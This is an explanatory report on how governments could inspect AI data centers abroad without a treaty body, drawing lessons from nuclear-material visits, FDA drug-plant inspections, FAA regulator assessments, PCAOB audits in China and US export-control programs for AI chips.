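# Inspecting and verifying AI training and deployment sites abroad without a treaty body

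## What does it mean to inspect AI sites abroad without an international inspectorate?

In an inspection of an AI site abroad, officials from one country (the inspecting state), or auditors they appoint, visit a data center in another country (the host state) to check the operator's claims about it. An international organization with its own inspectors does this work for nuclear material, but no such organization exists for AI. A government worried about a foreign data center therefore has to arrange its own access or rely on what it can learn from outside.

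### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a warehouse of computers with a very large electricity supply. The computers hold AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100. The processing power these chips provide is called compute. The site also has transformers, generators and cooling equipment. Losing any of these can take a large cluster offline, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from Brookings, a Washington research institute. A single training facility may need at least 200 acres of land, and the largest AI sites may draw 5 million gallons of water a day, about as much as a city of 50,000 people, according to World Economic Forum figures quoted in The Sociable's *Land, Energy, Water for Data Centers Are 'Non-Negotiable Prerequisites' for AI Infrastructure*.

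The valuable contents take up far less room. They include the chips, some small enough to smuggle, along with training data, proprietary software and model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

A training site is a data center where a developer creates an AI model or develops it further. Its chips work together on one job for a long time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips for multiple months. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train. A deployment site runs finished models for users, which is called inference. Companies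 have a reason to put inference near users, who notice delay, but they can train models wherever land and power are cheap.

The distinction between training and deployment is less clear in practice. Many chips can do both, and developers now use a good deal of inference in their own research, which Brookings counts among the sensitive activities. The International Energy Agency sees a decisive shift of energy use from training to inference, while the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI found the trend unclear. A government that classes a site as "deployment only" is making a claim about how the site is used, and that use can change without any change to the hardware.

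Large AI work is concentrated in a few places because few organizations can pay for it. The compute behind frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board bases its case for building verification on compute on this concentration. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can detect, count and withhold. US export rules also give each chip a total processing performance (TPP) score, which a regulator can add up across a building.

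### What a state may want to verify

The simplest task for inspectors is to establish where the chips are and how many there are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a procedure in which inspectors compare the number and serial numbers of the chips in a building with the records of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Export officials call such a visit an end-use check. They confirm that an exported item is where the license or declaration said it would be, and that its holder uses it as stated. They are looking for diversion, the unauthorized transfer of an item, or access to it, to another user or country. The count covers only the chips inside the building, and inspectors can notice that a chip is missing only if the records list it.

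An inspector can check a site's physical security by looking at fences, locks and guards, and by trying doors. But walking through the site will not reveal whether an outsider could copy the model weights over the network, because that depends on software settings and on who holds which passwords.

Checking how a site is used also means checking who rents its chips, and the evidence for that is in contracts, account records and payments. A company in a third country can use the chips remotely even if every chip is where the exporter declared it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this kind of cross-border renting among the ways around any check that depends on the hardware's location.

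Inspectors would find it much harder to verify what software the chips are running than to verify the hardware, because a rack training a forbidden model looks the same to a visitor as one answering users' questions. Baker and colleagues say a verifier must establish both that the declared uses are what the operator says they are and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors probably could not detect an unauthorized training run unless the chips kept activity logs.

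*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The inspecting side records a hash (a short digital fingerprint) and a time for that traffic. If the inspecting side later asks, the operator has to show that the declared workloads correspond to the recorded traffic. An undeclared job should produce a mismatch. The method deliberately does not check whether the declared workloads were permitted, and like any check on chip use, it covers only monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the latter point about secret data centers, and adds that methods for proving which data went into a model need more research before they can be used.

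Last, a state may want to know whether a model passed the tests that a standard requires. This is again a fact about software, and verifying it requires showing that the tested model is the one the site runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers compliance with testing protocols verifiable now or soon. It is much less hopeful about the properties of the models themselves, which even their developers often cannot verify. An inspecting state may therefore be able to confirm that a test took place and what the score was, but it cannot determine whether the test was a good one by inspecting the site.

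*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scheme for AI audits. The top level adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and monitoring built to catch active deception, and the scheme's designers call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about rules for data centers in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think states could verify compliance within a few years, but their approach requires special verification hardware inside the data centers and a separate computing facility that both sides have checked. For now, a visiting inspector can count chips and examine locks and records, but cannot verify much of the rest.

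### What a treaty body does, and why AI lacks one

A treaty body is an international organization that a treaty empowers to verify compliance. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. States declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors visit the facilities to check the declarations and report the result. Between visits, the agency relies on remote surveillance, satellite images and numbered seals that show tampering. States that join the system accept inspection in advance, so nobody has to negotiate entry to each building. The findings are also harder to dismiss because they come from an international organization rather than a rival government.

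No organization inspects AI sites abroad as of December 2026. In a July opinion piece, *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) observed that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. The UN has a scientific panel that assesses evidence, a Global Dialogue where governments talk, and a new commission. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, describes the commission's mandate as practical rather than regulatory.

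On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a treaty-based organization for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. The functions that Magliveras (2026) lists from the agreement include matching supply with demand, building capacity, and aligning technical standards and governance rules, but not declarations or inspections. WAICO could conceivably produce standards that inspectors later use, but its reach would be uneven because the 37 members in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) do not include the United States, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia.

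An inspectorate is unlikely to appear soon. About 400 scientists called in October for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reports (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). But Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, sees little hope for now that Washington and Beijing will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. According to the London institute Chatham House, the United States sees no gain in tying its own industry to international rules, and China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

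### Four arrangements without a treaty body

Most designs for AI verification depend on inspectors visiting the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven rely on on-site inspectors and only four on mechanisms built into the chips. These proposals are designed for international agreements, which would give the inspectors their authority. Without an agreement, that authority has to come from elsewhere, and there are four possible sources.

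A state can inspect sites abroad unilaterally if it controls something the operator or host wants, such as a supply of AI chips, and makes visits a condition of getting it. The US State Department already does this with arms sales. Under its Blue Lantern program, as Wasil and colleagues describe it, officials check the parties to a sale before granting a license and can check again after shipment. For chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes announced or unannounced visits according to risk level and compliance history. In this approach, called risk-based inspection, officials decide which sites to visit and how often based on the likely harm and the likelihood of a violation. Leverage can get inspectors in quickly, but it works only on operators and hosts that still want what the inspecting state controls.

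Two governments can agree to bilateral visits, settling in writing which sites are open, how often, and what the visitors may look at. These terms can be narrow. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year, in which each side's inspectors did tasks such as counting the warheads on a missile. An AI agreement could be a memorandum between ministries rather than a treaty. The host may well ask for equal access in return, and an inspecting state with many sites of its own has to decide whether it would accept that.

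**Recognition of the host state's inspections.** The host's regulator inspects the site, and the inspecting state examines the regulator. Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of Trager's article, notes that the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering assess whether governments regulate properly and leave the companies to national authorities. Two states could do the same without founding a new body. This approach takes less work and is less likely to offend the host. It is weakest where the host government has invested in the data center, and Gulf states have put sovereign wealth into such infrastructure.

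**Accredited private auditors** are firms that a government approves to inspect a site and report on it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would let them stand in for BIS officials. Leading US AI companies have pledged to hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026, according to a White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), but those auditors will examine the companies' models, and the pledge does not provide for inspecting data centers abroad. A private firm has no power to enter a building, so the operator must consent or be required by a license to let it in. If the operator pays the auditor, the inspecting state has to consider how candid the report will be.

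These arrangements can be combined. For example, an export license might require the visit and a private auditor might carry it out. All of them work better with a shared standard, meaning written requirements that both states accept, whether or not they are binding. Without one, the inspector and the operator can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anything is wrong. A state can also check some things without the host's cooperation, through satellites and intelligence. Arms control specialists call these methods national technical means.

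### Why the question is pressing

Companies and governments are building data centers quickly, some of them abroad. Global demand for data centers could triple by 2030, according to the Atlantic Council's *The road to the AI Impact Summit*. Brookings writes that scarce equipment, local moratoriums on new data centers, and grid connections that can take years may push American projects overseas. Other countries offer energy, quick permits and subsidies. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. But Brookings also notes that the United States still connects new sites to power faster than most countries do.

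The Brookings paper groups its security concerns into four categories, and inspection helps with some much more than others. It helps most with the theft of weights, sabotage and covert access, because an inspector can examine at least some of the defenses. It helps less with jurisdiction, because a host government may have lawful powers to make a company disclose data or alter its operations, and a clean inspection report gives no protection against a later order. Inspection hardly helps against physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, and the fire suppression systems then added water damage.

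The remaining concern is that dependency on a host state can weaken inspection. Data centers are expensive and slow to replace, so the host gains influence over the companies and governments that rely on them. Before the chips ship, the supplying country can make access for inspectors a condition of the sale. Once the site is running and its owners cannot easily leave, the host can more easily refuse that access.

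Brookings has not yet said how likely any of this is. Its paper sets out a research agenda from the US government's point of view, with funding from Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google, which builds data centers. Another government may be just as worried about a site in the United States and have much less to bargain with.

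## How have states inspected foreign facilities in other industries?

Governments have sent inspectors into other countries for decades without an international body. Under four separate programs, American officials have visited foreign sites that hold US-supplied nuclear material, inspected foreign drug plants, assessed foreign aviation regulators, and inspected audit firms in China. None of these programs gave them a right of entry that they could enforce on the spot. They got in because the host or the operator wanted something from the United States, such as fuel, customers or investors. How well each program worked depended a good deal on whether Washington could still withhold that benefit later.

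### Nuclear material the United States has exported

The United States exports nuclear fuel and equipment under bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements. The partner guarantees that it will use the material peacefully, secure it, and not transfer it to others without American consent. Thousands of kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, from which a state or a terrorist group could make a bomb, have built up abroad under these agreements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the government monitored this uranium. Most of what the public knows about American visits to the sites that hold it comes from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) and a later audit.

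The standard for the visits is a set of IAEA guidelines on physical protection, which sort nuclear material into categories by type, quantity and enrichment. Category I, the most dangerous, starts at 2 kilograms of separated plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh highly enriched uranium. The recommended protection includes vaults, perimeter barriers, intrusion sensors, alarms and a trained guard force. States follow the guidelines voluntarily, and the IAEA does not enforce them. The agency's own inspectors check the material that states declare, but not how well states guard it. They do not record which country supplied the material, and the agency keeps its findings confidential unless the parties agree otherwise. The United States therefore had to arrange its own visits to find out whether its uranium was safe, even with a treaty body in place.

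GAO reviewed the 27 nuclear cooperation agreements then in force and found that none gave American officials a specific right to verify how well a partner secured American nuclear material. Most provided only for review and consultation. Since 1974, teams from the Department of Energy (at first its predecessor), the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have therefore visited only where the host let them. The agencies had more leverage to get a visit when a partner applied for more highly enriched uranium or expected its stock of American plutonium to grow, and GAO identified three such cases from the decade before its report. They had much less leverage after delivery. The United States may demand its material back from a partner without nuclear weapons that explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards, but officials told GAO that it had never used this right.

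From 1994 through 2010, the teams made 55 visits. Sites met the IAEA guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other 7 are unknown because the team could not assess the site or the records are missing. Security was below the guidelines on about 44 percent of the visits with a known result. This percentage can't be generalized to all foreign sites, because the teams did not choose sites at random and the hosts had a say in the choice.

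Some of the visits led to better security. At one site the team recommended perimeter fences with sensors between them, video systems and vehicle barriers. When GAO's auditors came later, they could not go inside the building, but they saw an armed guard outside it and workers putting up a 12-foot fence. Staff at a different site, however, described the American visit as a "tour" and said they had received no written observations. In the early 2000s the supervisor of a research reactor objected to a critical assessment, arguing that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation. The Americans could argue for improvements and offer to pay for them, but they could not order any.

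The agencies were worst at deciding where to go. They gave priority to countries with Category I material, and since a recommendation in 1987 they had aimed to visit each of these at least once every five years. GAO estimated that they met this goal for 2 countries and missed it for 21. Teams had never visited 12 facilities that, according to export records, had received Category I quantities. After a poor result, they took five years or longer to return in 13 of the 21 cases. The Department of Energy had a list of priority countries but had not discussed it with the other agencies. Its officials argued that the best measure of success was that nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s. This is a weak measure because a badly guarded site can go for decades without a theft. The facility that lost two fuel rods in the 1970s was still well below the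 guidelines in 1990.

More basically, the government did not know where its uranium was. Its database recorded what had left the country, but not where the material was now or what had happened to it in a reactor. In 1992 Congress asked for a full account. For the January 1993 report, officials could verify the location of 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms, or less than 7 percent. They had only 90 days, and in 8 cases the partner did not answer in time. Where partners did answer, the two sides' figures matched in 22 cases and differed in 6. The short deadline explains some of the gap, but the agencies issued no further report after it passed.

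Comparing records every year would have helped. Australia, a large uranium exporter, does this with every partner and reports the results to its parliament. The United States did it with five partners, only one of which exchanged figures for each facility. American officials did not ask for more because the agreements are reciprocal. Under facility-level reporting, Australia would have had to account for a few sites holding American material, while the United States would have had to account for hundreds holding Australian material. Any country with many sites of its own is likely to face the same problem.

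The agencies disagreed with most of GAO's recommendations but later carried out some of them. By September 2012 they had a formal method for ranking visits by four criteria, and by June 2013 the Department of Energy had a first inventory of the exported highly enriched uranium, twenty years after the failed attempt. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) also reported better results. Of the 43 sites that teams assessed between April 2009 and March 2015, 32 met the guidelines at the first visit. (GAO also lists 13 that did not, which would make 45 sites, so the proportion is approximate.) But the auditors identified 11 important sites that no team had visited in over 20 years, which together held more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium. Some countries had refused access, and GAO mentions resistance from major allies. Cooperation can also end quickly, as it did in December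 2014, when Russia cut back the Department of Energy's work there. The department had finished security upgrades at 3 of 11 planned buildings, and Russia gave no assurance about the rest.

In its later notes on the recommendations, GAO accepted that teams had visited every country with Category I material within the previous five years, and all such sites as far as access allowed. But the United States never got the right to visit. The State Department told GAO in 2015 that it had not asked for this right because it did not believe partners would agree, and the new agreements that GAO reviewed did not include it. Poor relations with some countries still limited American nuclear security work there, according to GAO's *Overseas Nuclear Material Security* (2023).

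### Drug plants that supply the American market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a far larger program and has a better bargaining position. Drugs for the American market must meet the same manufacturing rules wherever they are made, and those rules are US law rather than an international guideline. Inspectors look at how a plant controls its materials, production, equipment, packaging and laboratory work. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), 73 percent of the registered plants making active ingredients for the United States were overseas as of March 2021, as were 52 percent of those making finished drugs.

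If an American firm refuses an inspection, the FDA can seek a warrant. It has no such power in India or China, but it can put the firm on import alert, which allows officials to hold its products at the US border, according to an FDA official's remarks reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The plant's owner can still refuse, but only by giving up American customers. The FDA also uses import alerts to enforce its inspection findings. Sun Pharmaceutical's plant at Halol in Gujarat received the FDA's most severe classification after a June 2025 inspection, and that December it was still under an import alert and could not send most of its products to the United States, according to Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026). Unlike the leverage from a uranium license, this threat does not weaken over time, because a drugmaker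 needs the border to be open for every shipment.

The FDA chooses plants for routine visits with a risk score and moves any plant it has not inspected for five years to the front of the queue. The score can only rank plants the agency knows about, and its register has both included plants that did not need inspection and omitted plants that were subject to it. Some foreign firms registered although they sold nothing in the United States, because at home a registration looked like FDA approval. In fiscal years 2017 and 2018, about 40 percent of the inspections assigned to the FDA's China office were for plants that turned out not to need one. Local staff then began phoning each newly registered firm, and by 2019 the share had fallen below 10 percent. Omissions are harder to correct. If a Chinese firm sells an ingredient to a German manufacturer that ships the finished medicine to the United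 States, the Chinese plant is subject to inspection but may never have registered. FDA officials told GAO they believed the number of such plants was substantial.

For most of the program's history, inspectors also gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice, while inspections in the United States were nearly always unannounced. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) reports that the agency gave notice because it wanted the right records and people to be there and because its staff had to arrange travel, visas and entry to the plant. Investigators told GAO that the notice made it harder to see how a plant ran from day to day. They also often had to rely on translators supplied by the inspected firm. Staff who lived in the country needed to give no more than five days' notice, but GAO found that they took part in just 27 percent of inspections in China and 10 percent in India in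 fiscal year 2018. The FDA tried short notice in India from January 2014 to August 2015 but dropped it, partly because nobody had decided how to evaluate the results.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. It noted that its inspectors already found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign firms as at American ones, even though the foreign firms had been warned of inspections. It also said it would clarify its rules so that investigators refuse hotels and taxis arranged by the companies. In India, where the FDA used to arrange visits through local authorities, the share of unannounced inspections rose from 47 to 87 percent in a year, according to News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*. The outlet counts the year to the end of March, while the FDA's fiscal year ends in September.

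Early figures from India are mixed on whether unannounced inspections uncover more violations. Rediff counted 212 FDA inspections of Indian drug plants with known outcomes in 2025, down from 284 in 2024. The most severe classification fell from 20 cases to 11, or from 7 to 5 percent of inspections. The share of inspections with no objectionable findings also fell, from 56 to 51 percent. Cases in between fell from 106 to 92 but rose as a share of inspections, from 37 to 43 percent. Unannounced visits may be turning up minor faults more often, or the FDA may be visiting different plants. One year of figures is too little to tell which, but an analyst quoted by Rediff favors a version of the second explanation, in which the weakest plants have already dropped out and inspectors have moved on to more complex products.

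Staffing also limits foreign inspections. During the pandemic, the FDA made three foreign drug inspections between March and October 1, 2020, compared with more than 600 over the same period in each of the two previous years. In the agency's 2022 plan, more than 80 percent of routine inspections were for plants it had never inspected or had not inspected in five years, which left little room to choose plants by risk. In November 2021, 8 of the 20 posts for investigators who work only abroad were vacant, as were 5 of the 15 in the China and India offices. Officials told GAO that recruiting is hard because investigators often work alone in a foreign plant on a tight schedule.

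Drug imports have meanwhile grown faster than FDA inspections. *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge*, an EIN Presswire press release for a study of the decade to 2024, reports that the FDA made about 102 inspections in China per billion dollars of drug imports in 2014 and about 18 in 2024. Some of that fall reflects the growth of imports, and a plant that doubles its sales does not need twice as many visits. The study also found objectionable conditions in about 62 percent of foreign inspections and 49 percent of American ones, a smaller gap than the FDA's own figures show for serious deficiencies. The study's lead author runs a company that sells regulatory intelligence.

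The FDA makes about 3,000 foreign inspections a year in more than 90 countries across all the products it regulates, and its total at home and abroad passed 17,000 in fiscal year 2025 (FDA, 2026). RAPS reported that the agency's catalog for drugs alone has listed 4,619 plants, 41 percent of them in the United States. To inspect more plants with the same staff, the FDA began a pilot of one-day visits in April 2026. It had completed about 46 by the end of that month, most with nothing to correct (FDA, 2026). Investigators can stay longer if they see a problem, and the FDA uses the results to update its risk scores, including any mismatch between what a plant registered and what it does. The pilot excludes high-risk and complex plants. The FDA's announcement does not say whether the pilot covers foreign plants, but a law-firm note, Mondaq's *FDA’s One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026),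 says it does.

The FDA can also save a trip by using another government's inspection in place of its own. Its staff read the foreign regulator's report, decide whether to accept it, and then assign their own classification.

### Aviation regulators instead of airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies much more heavily on other governments. Since 1992, its International Aviation Safety Assessment program (IASA) has assessed the authority that supervises a country's airlines, not the airlines. The program is the closest working model for recognizing a host state's own inspections.

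The standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and cover crew licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. An FAA team visits the country's aviation authority and works through a fixed list of questions. The team checks whether the country has an aviation law and detailed regulations, whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors and gives them technical guidance, and whether it licenses airlines properly, keeps monitoring them and makes them fix the problems it finds. ICAO also audits its member states, but the FAA makes its own assessment.

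The FAA gets access to other countries because their airlines want to fly to the United States. A foreign airline needs American permission to do so, and the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires states to recognize each other's certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. The FAA therefore assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or carry passengers under an American airline's flight number. This largely determines which countries the FAA assesses, since a country with no such flights has little reason to invite the assessors and the FAA has little reason to send them.

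Countries are rated Category 1 or Category 2. Airlines from a Category 1 country can expand as their permits allow. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American flights, under closer scrutiny, but cannot add new ones. Their American partners must also remove their own flight numbers from those flights. Countries work hard to get out of Category 2. India lost its top rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and took more than two years to regain it. In that time, American carriers could add routes between the two countries, but Mexican carriers could not. Thailand was in Category 2 from December 2015 to April 2025.

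The method costs the inspecting state little, and in some cases it has left the host with a better regulator. But the rating applies to a whole country, so it penalizes careful airlines where supervision is poor and benefits careless ones where supervision is good. A downgrade also lets existing flights continue, so it does not remove any danger they already pose. Countries have to maintain their supervision to keep a good rating. Mexico lost and regained Category 1 in 2010, then lost it again in 2021.

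### Audit firms in China

The dispute over Chinese audit firms shows how long a host state can resist foreign inspections and what led it to agree. Companies that sell shares in the United States must publish audited accounts. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit these companies, including foreign firms. The Board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors select particular audits, read the working papers and question the auditors to check whether the work met the Board's auditing standards.

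Foreign audit firms register with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), so on paper the Chinese firms had accepted its inspections. But the Chinese government, citing sovereignty and state secrets, would not let them open their working papers to American inspectors, even as the PCAOB came to inspect firms in more than 50 other jurisdictions. A cooperation agreement in 2013 did not solve the problem. As long as Chinese companies could still raise money in New York, neither they nor Beijing had much reason to give way.

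In December 2020, Congress gave China a reason to admit US audit inspectors by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the US securities regulator to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later cut to two. Because the ban was mandatory, it did not depend on an official deciding that the time was right for a dispute with China. In December 2021 the Board determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and in August 2022 it signed a protocol on inspections with the Chinese authorities.

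The Board had insisted on choosing the firms and audits itself, seeing complete working papers without redactions, and interviewing staff. Chinese regulators said that under the resulting protocol the Americans would receive documents through them and hold interviews with their participation, whereas the Board emphasized its own discretion. To test the protocol, more than 30 of the Board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 the Board announced that it had received complete access. Its reports, published the following May, identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, meaning that the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The Board called this unacceptable but in line with first inspections in other countries.

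A clear penalty with a deadline achieved in under two years what more than ten years of negotiation had not. It worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors, but it did not work on all of them. In August 2022, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would also put them beyond the inspectors' reach.

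### What carries over to AI

A foreign data center is in some ways more like a reactor using American uranium than a drug plant with American customers. Once the supplier has shipped the chips, its influence depends mostly on whether the buyer wants more, as with uranium. This is why using export licenses to secure access to AI sites matters so much. Import alerts have no equivalent here, because they rely on officials being able to hold a drug plant's pills at a port. A model trained abroad can stay there, or its weights can cross the border as data, and its answers reach users over the internet. A government could forbid its own companies to deal with a data center that refused inspection, but it would have to find those dealings first, and the ban would not affect customers elsewhere.

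The agencies could not say where most of the uranium was, even though partners needed American consent to pass it on. Chips could be harder to track, because they are ordinary commercial goods that a buyer can resell through a broker in a third country. Chips are easier to identify, though, because a chip keeps its serial number, while uranium changes as a reactor burns it. If an exporting government compared its records with its partners' every year, as Australia does, it would at least know where to start looking for missing chips. The FDA's telephone calls to newly registered firms cost very little and would work just as well for chip buyers. But they would miss buyers who get their chips through a server manufacturer or dealer and appear in no declaration, just as the FDA's calls miss unregistered ingredient makers.

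The comparison with uranium fails for remote use, because a thief has to take uranium out of the building, whereas a forbidden customer can rent chips that never move. Drug inspectors can test samples, and a finished pill gives some evidence of how the plant made it. Checking who used a data center's chips would be more like the PCAOB's work in Hong Kong, where inspectors read records and questioned staff. China resisted that kind of access longest, and the operator of an AI site also has its own trade secrets to protect.

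Unannounced visits would help less at an AI site than at a drug plant, because an operator can stop a computing job before the inspectors get inside, while a drug maker can't rebuild a contaminated production line overnight. They would still be worthwhile for counting chips and testing locks. The FDA treats five years as the longest acceptable gap between inspections, and the nuclear teams could not keep to that interval. Five years is probably too long for an AI site, since the owner may have replaced most of the chips by then.

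The FDA has to choose among thousands of plants, while large-scale AI work takes place in relatively few data centers, so a small inspectorate could cover a larger share of them. The FAA's approach of assessing the host's regulator would save still more travel, but it requires a regulator with legal powers and trained inspectors, and a standard as settled as ICAO's. A host that wants AI chips badly enough might be willing to build such a regulator. Mexico and Thailand both repaired their aviation regulators to get their routes back, but Thailand took more than nine years, which is longer than most AI chips stay in use.

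## What gives a state access to an AI site in another country?

Officials have no right to enter premises in another country unless that country consents. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. To visit a data center, an inspecting state therefore needs the consent of both the host government and the operator. Switzerland even makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission.

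The *Lotus* judgment left states much freer to make laws about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The United States can forbid the owner of American chips in Malaysia to rent them to a Chinese company, although other governments may dispute its right to do so. But it cannot send officers to Malaysia to look for violations or seize the chips. It has to enforce the ban from home, for instance by blocking the next shipment or fining a supplier with American assets.

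### Why a host or an operator might agree

The most direct way to get access is an export license that requires visits. A buyer who refuses this condition gets no chips. If the buyer refuses visits after delivery, the exporting government can deny further licenses or put the company on a blacklist such as the US Entity List. Companies on that list need a license to receive controlled American goods. The government can also fine companies that break the rules, including foreign ones that do business in the United States. In June 2026 the German firm Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million over sensors and software it had exported to the Chinese company Huawei from outside the United States, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines to China through South Korea. It also had to audit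 its export compliance several times and certify the results to BIS. A settlement can therefore add checks that the original license lacked, but only for a company the government has already caught breaking the rules.

An operator's promise does not bind the host government, so a supplier may also ask the host for assurances. The host can promise to admit inspectors and to use its own laws against an operator who obstructs them, which no foreign government can do. If the host breaks its promise, the supplier usually cannot take it to court. It can delay licenses or downgrade the country's export status, but it may hesitate because this also hurts local companies that have done nothing wrong.

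Contracts avoid some sovereignty problems, since a private company's visit to its customer is not normally an official act. A chip maker can include a right to audit in the sales contract and send its own staff or an outside firm to inspect the site. Nvidia, for instance, has visited sites run by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. An operator that refuses an audit breaches the contract and may lose technical support or the next delivery. But the government that wanted the inspection is not a party to the contract and cannot enforce it, so it has to require the seller to include the clause, use it and pass on the findings. Sellers have little reason to be strict with good customers unless they face a penalty for leniency.

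A government can also use access to its market to get inspectors into a site, as the FDA does with drugs. It can threaten to keep the operator's services, or models trained at the site, from domestic customers. This threat doesn't work on an operator that serves only the government of its own country.

### The data center program of 2024

In October 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added on-site checks to its rules for AI data centers. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) extended the existing Validated End-User program to data centers in any country where advanced AI chips could be exported only with a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Approved sites could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment, which offered operators speed and certainty in return for openness, including on-site checks.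 BIS expected about ten applications.

An applicant had to describe its physical and network security, how it controlled employees' access, and how much compute each intended use would need. It also had to list current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with companies on US blacklists. A committee drawn from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviewed the application and could ask for a visit before approving it. One factor was whether the applicant had agreed to on-site reviews by American officials, who would look for diversion and misuse of the computing resources.

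Approved operators had to report every six months on the chips they held, when the chips had arrived and who had received them, how they were using their compute, and who their customers were. They also had to let officials review the records on site if BIS asked. They could move the chips to another building in the same country only if it was also one of their authorized sites. BIS could suspend or revoke the authorization at any time.

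The committee also considered whether the host government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. An interested company's national government had to raise this with the Commerce and State Departments. The program therefore involved both parties whose consent an inspector needs, but the rule did not explicitly require the host's assurances to include permission for American officials to visit.

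An operator lost little by refusing inspection, because it could stay out of the program and apply for ordinary licenses. A rejected applicant could do the same. If the chips later stopped needing a license for that destination, the conditions attached to them also ended, except that officials could still review the records of earlier shipments. A state that relies on export rules for access can therefore lose that access by relaxing the rules, even if nothing at the site has changed.

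In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule also split the data center program in two. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single authorization to build anywhere except arms-embargoed countries, provided they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. Other companies could get authorizations for specified places, up to a specified scale. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

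### The Gulf agreements and a withdrawn draft

The Trump administration turned to deals with individual governments, starting with the May 2025 agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements. The department did not specify these requirements, so outsiders cannot tell how much access American officials obtained.

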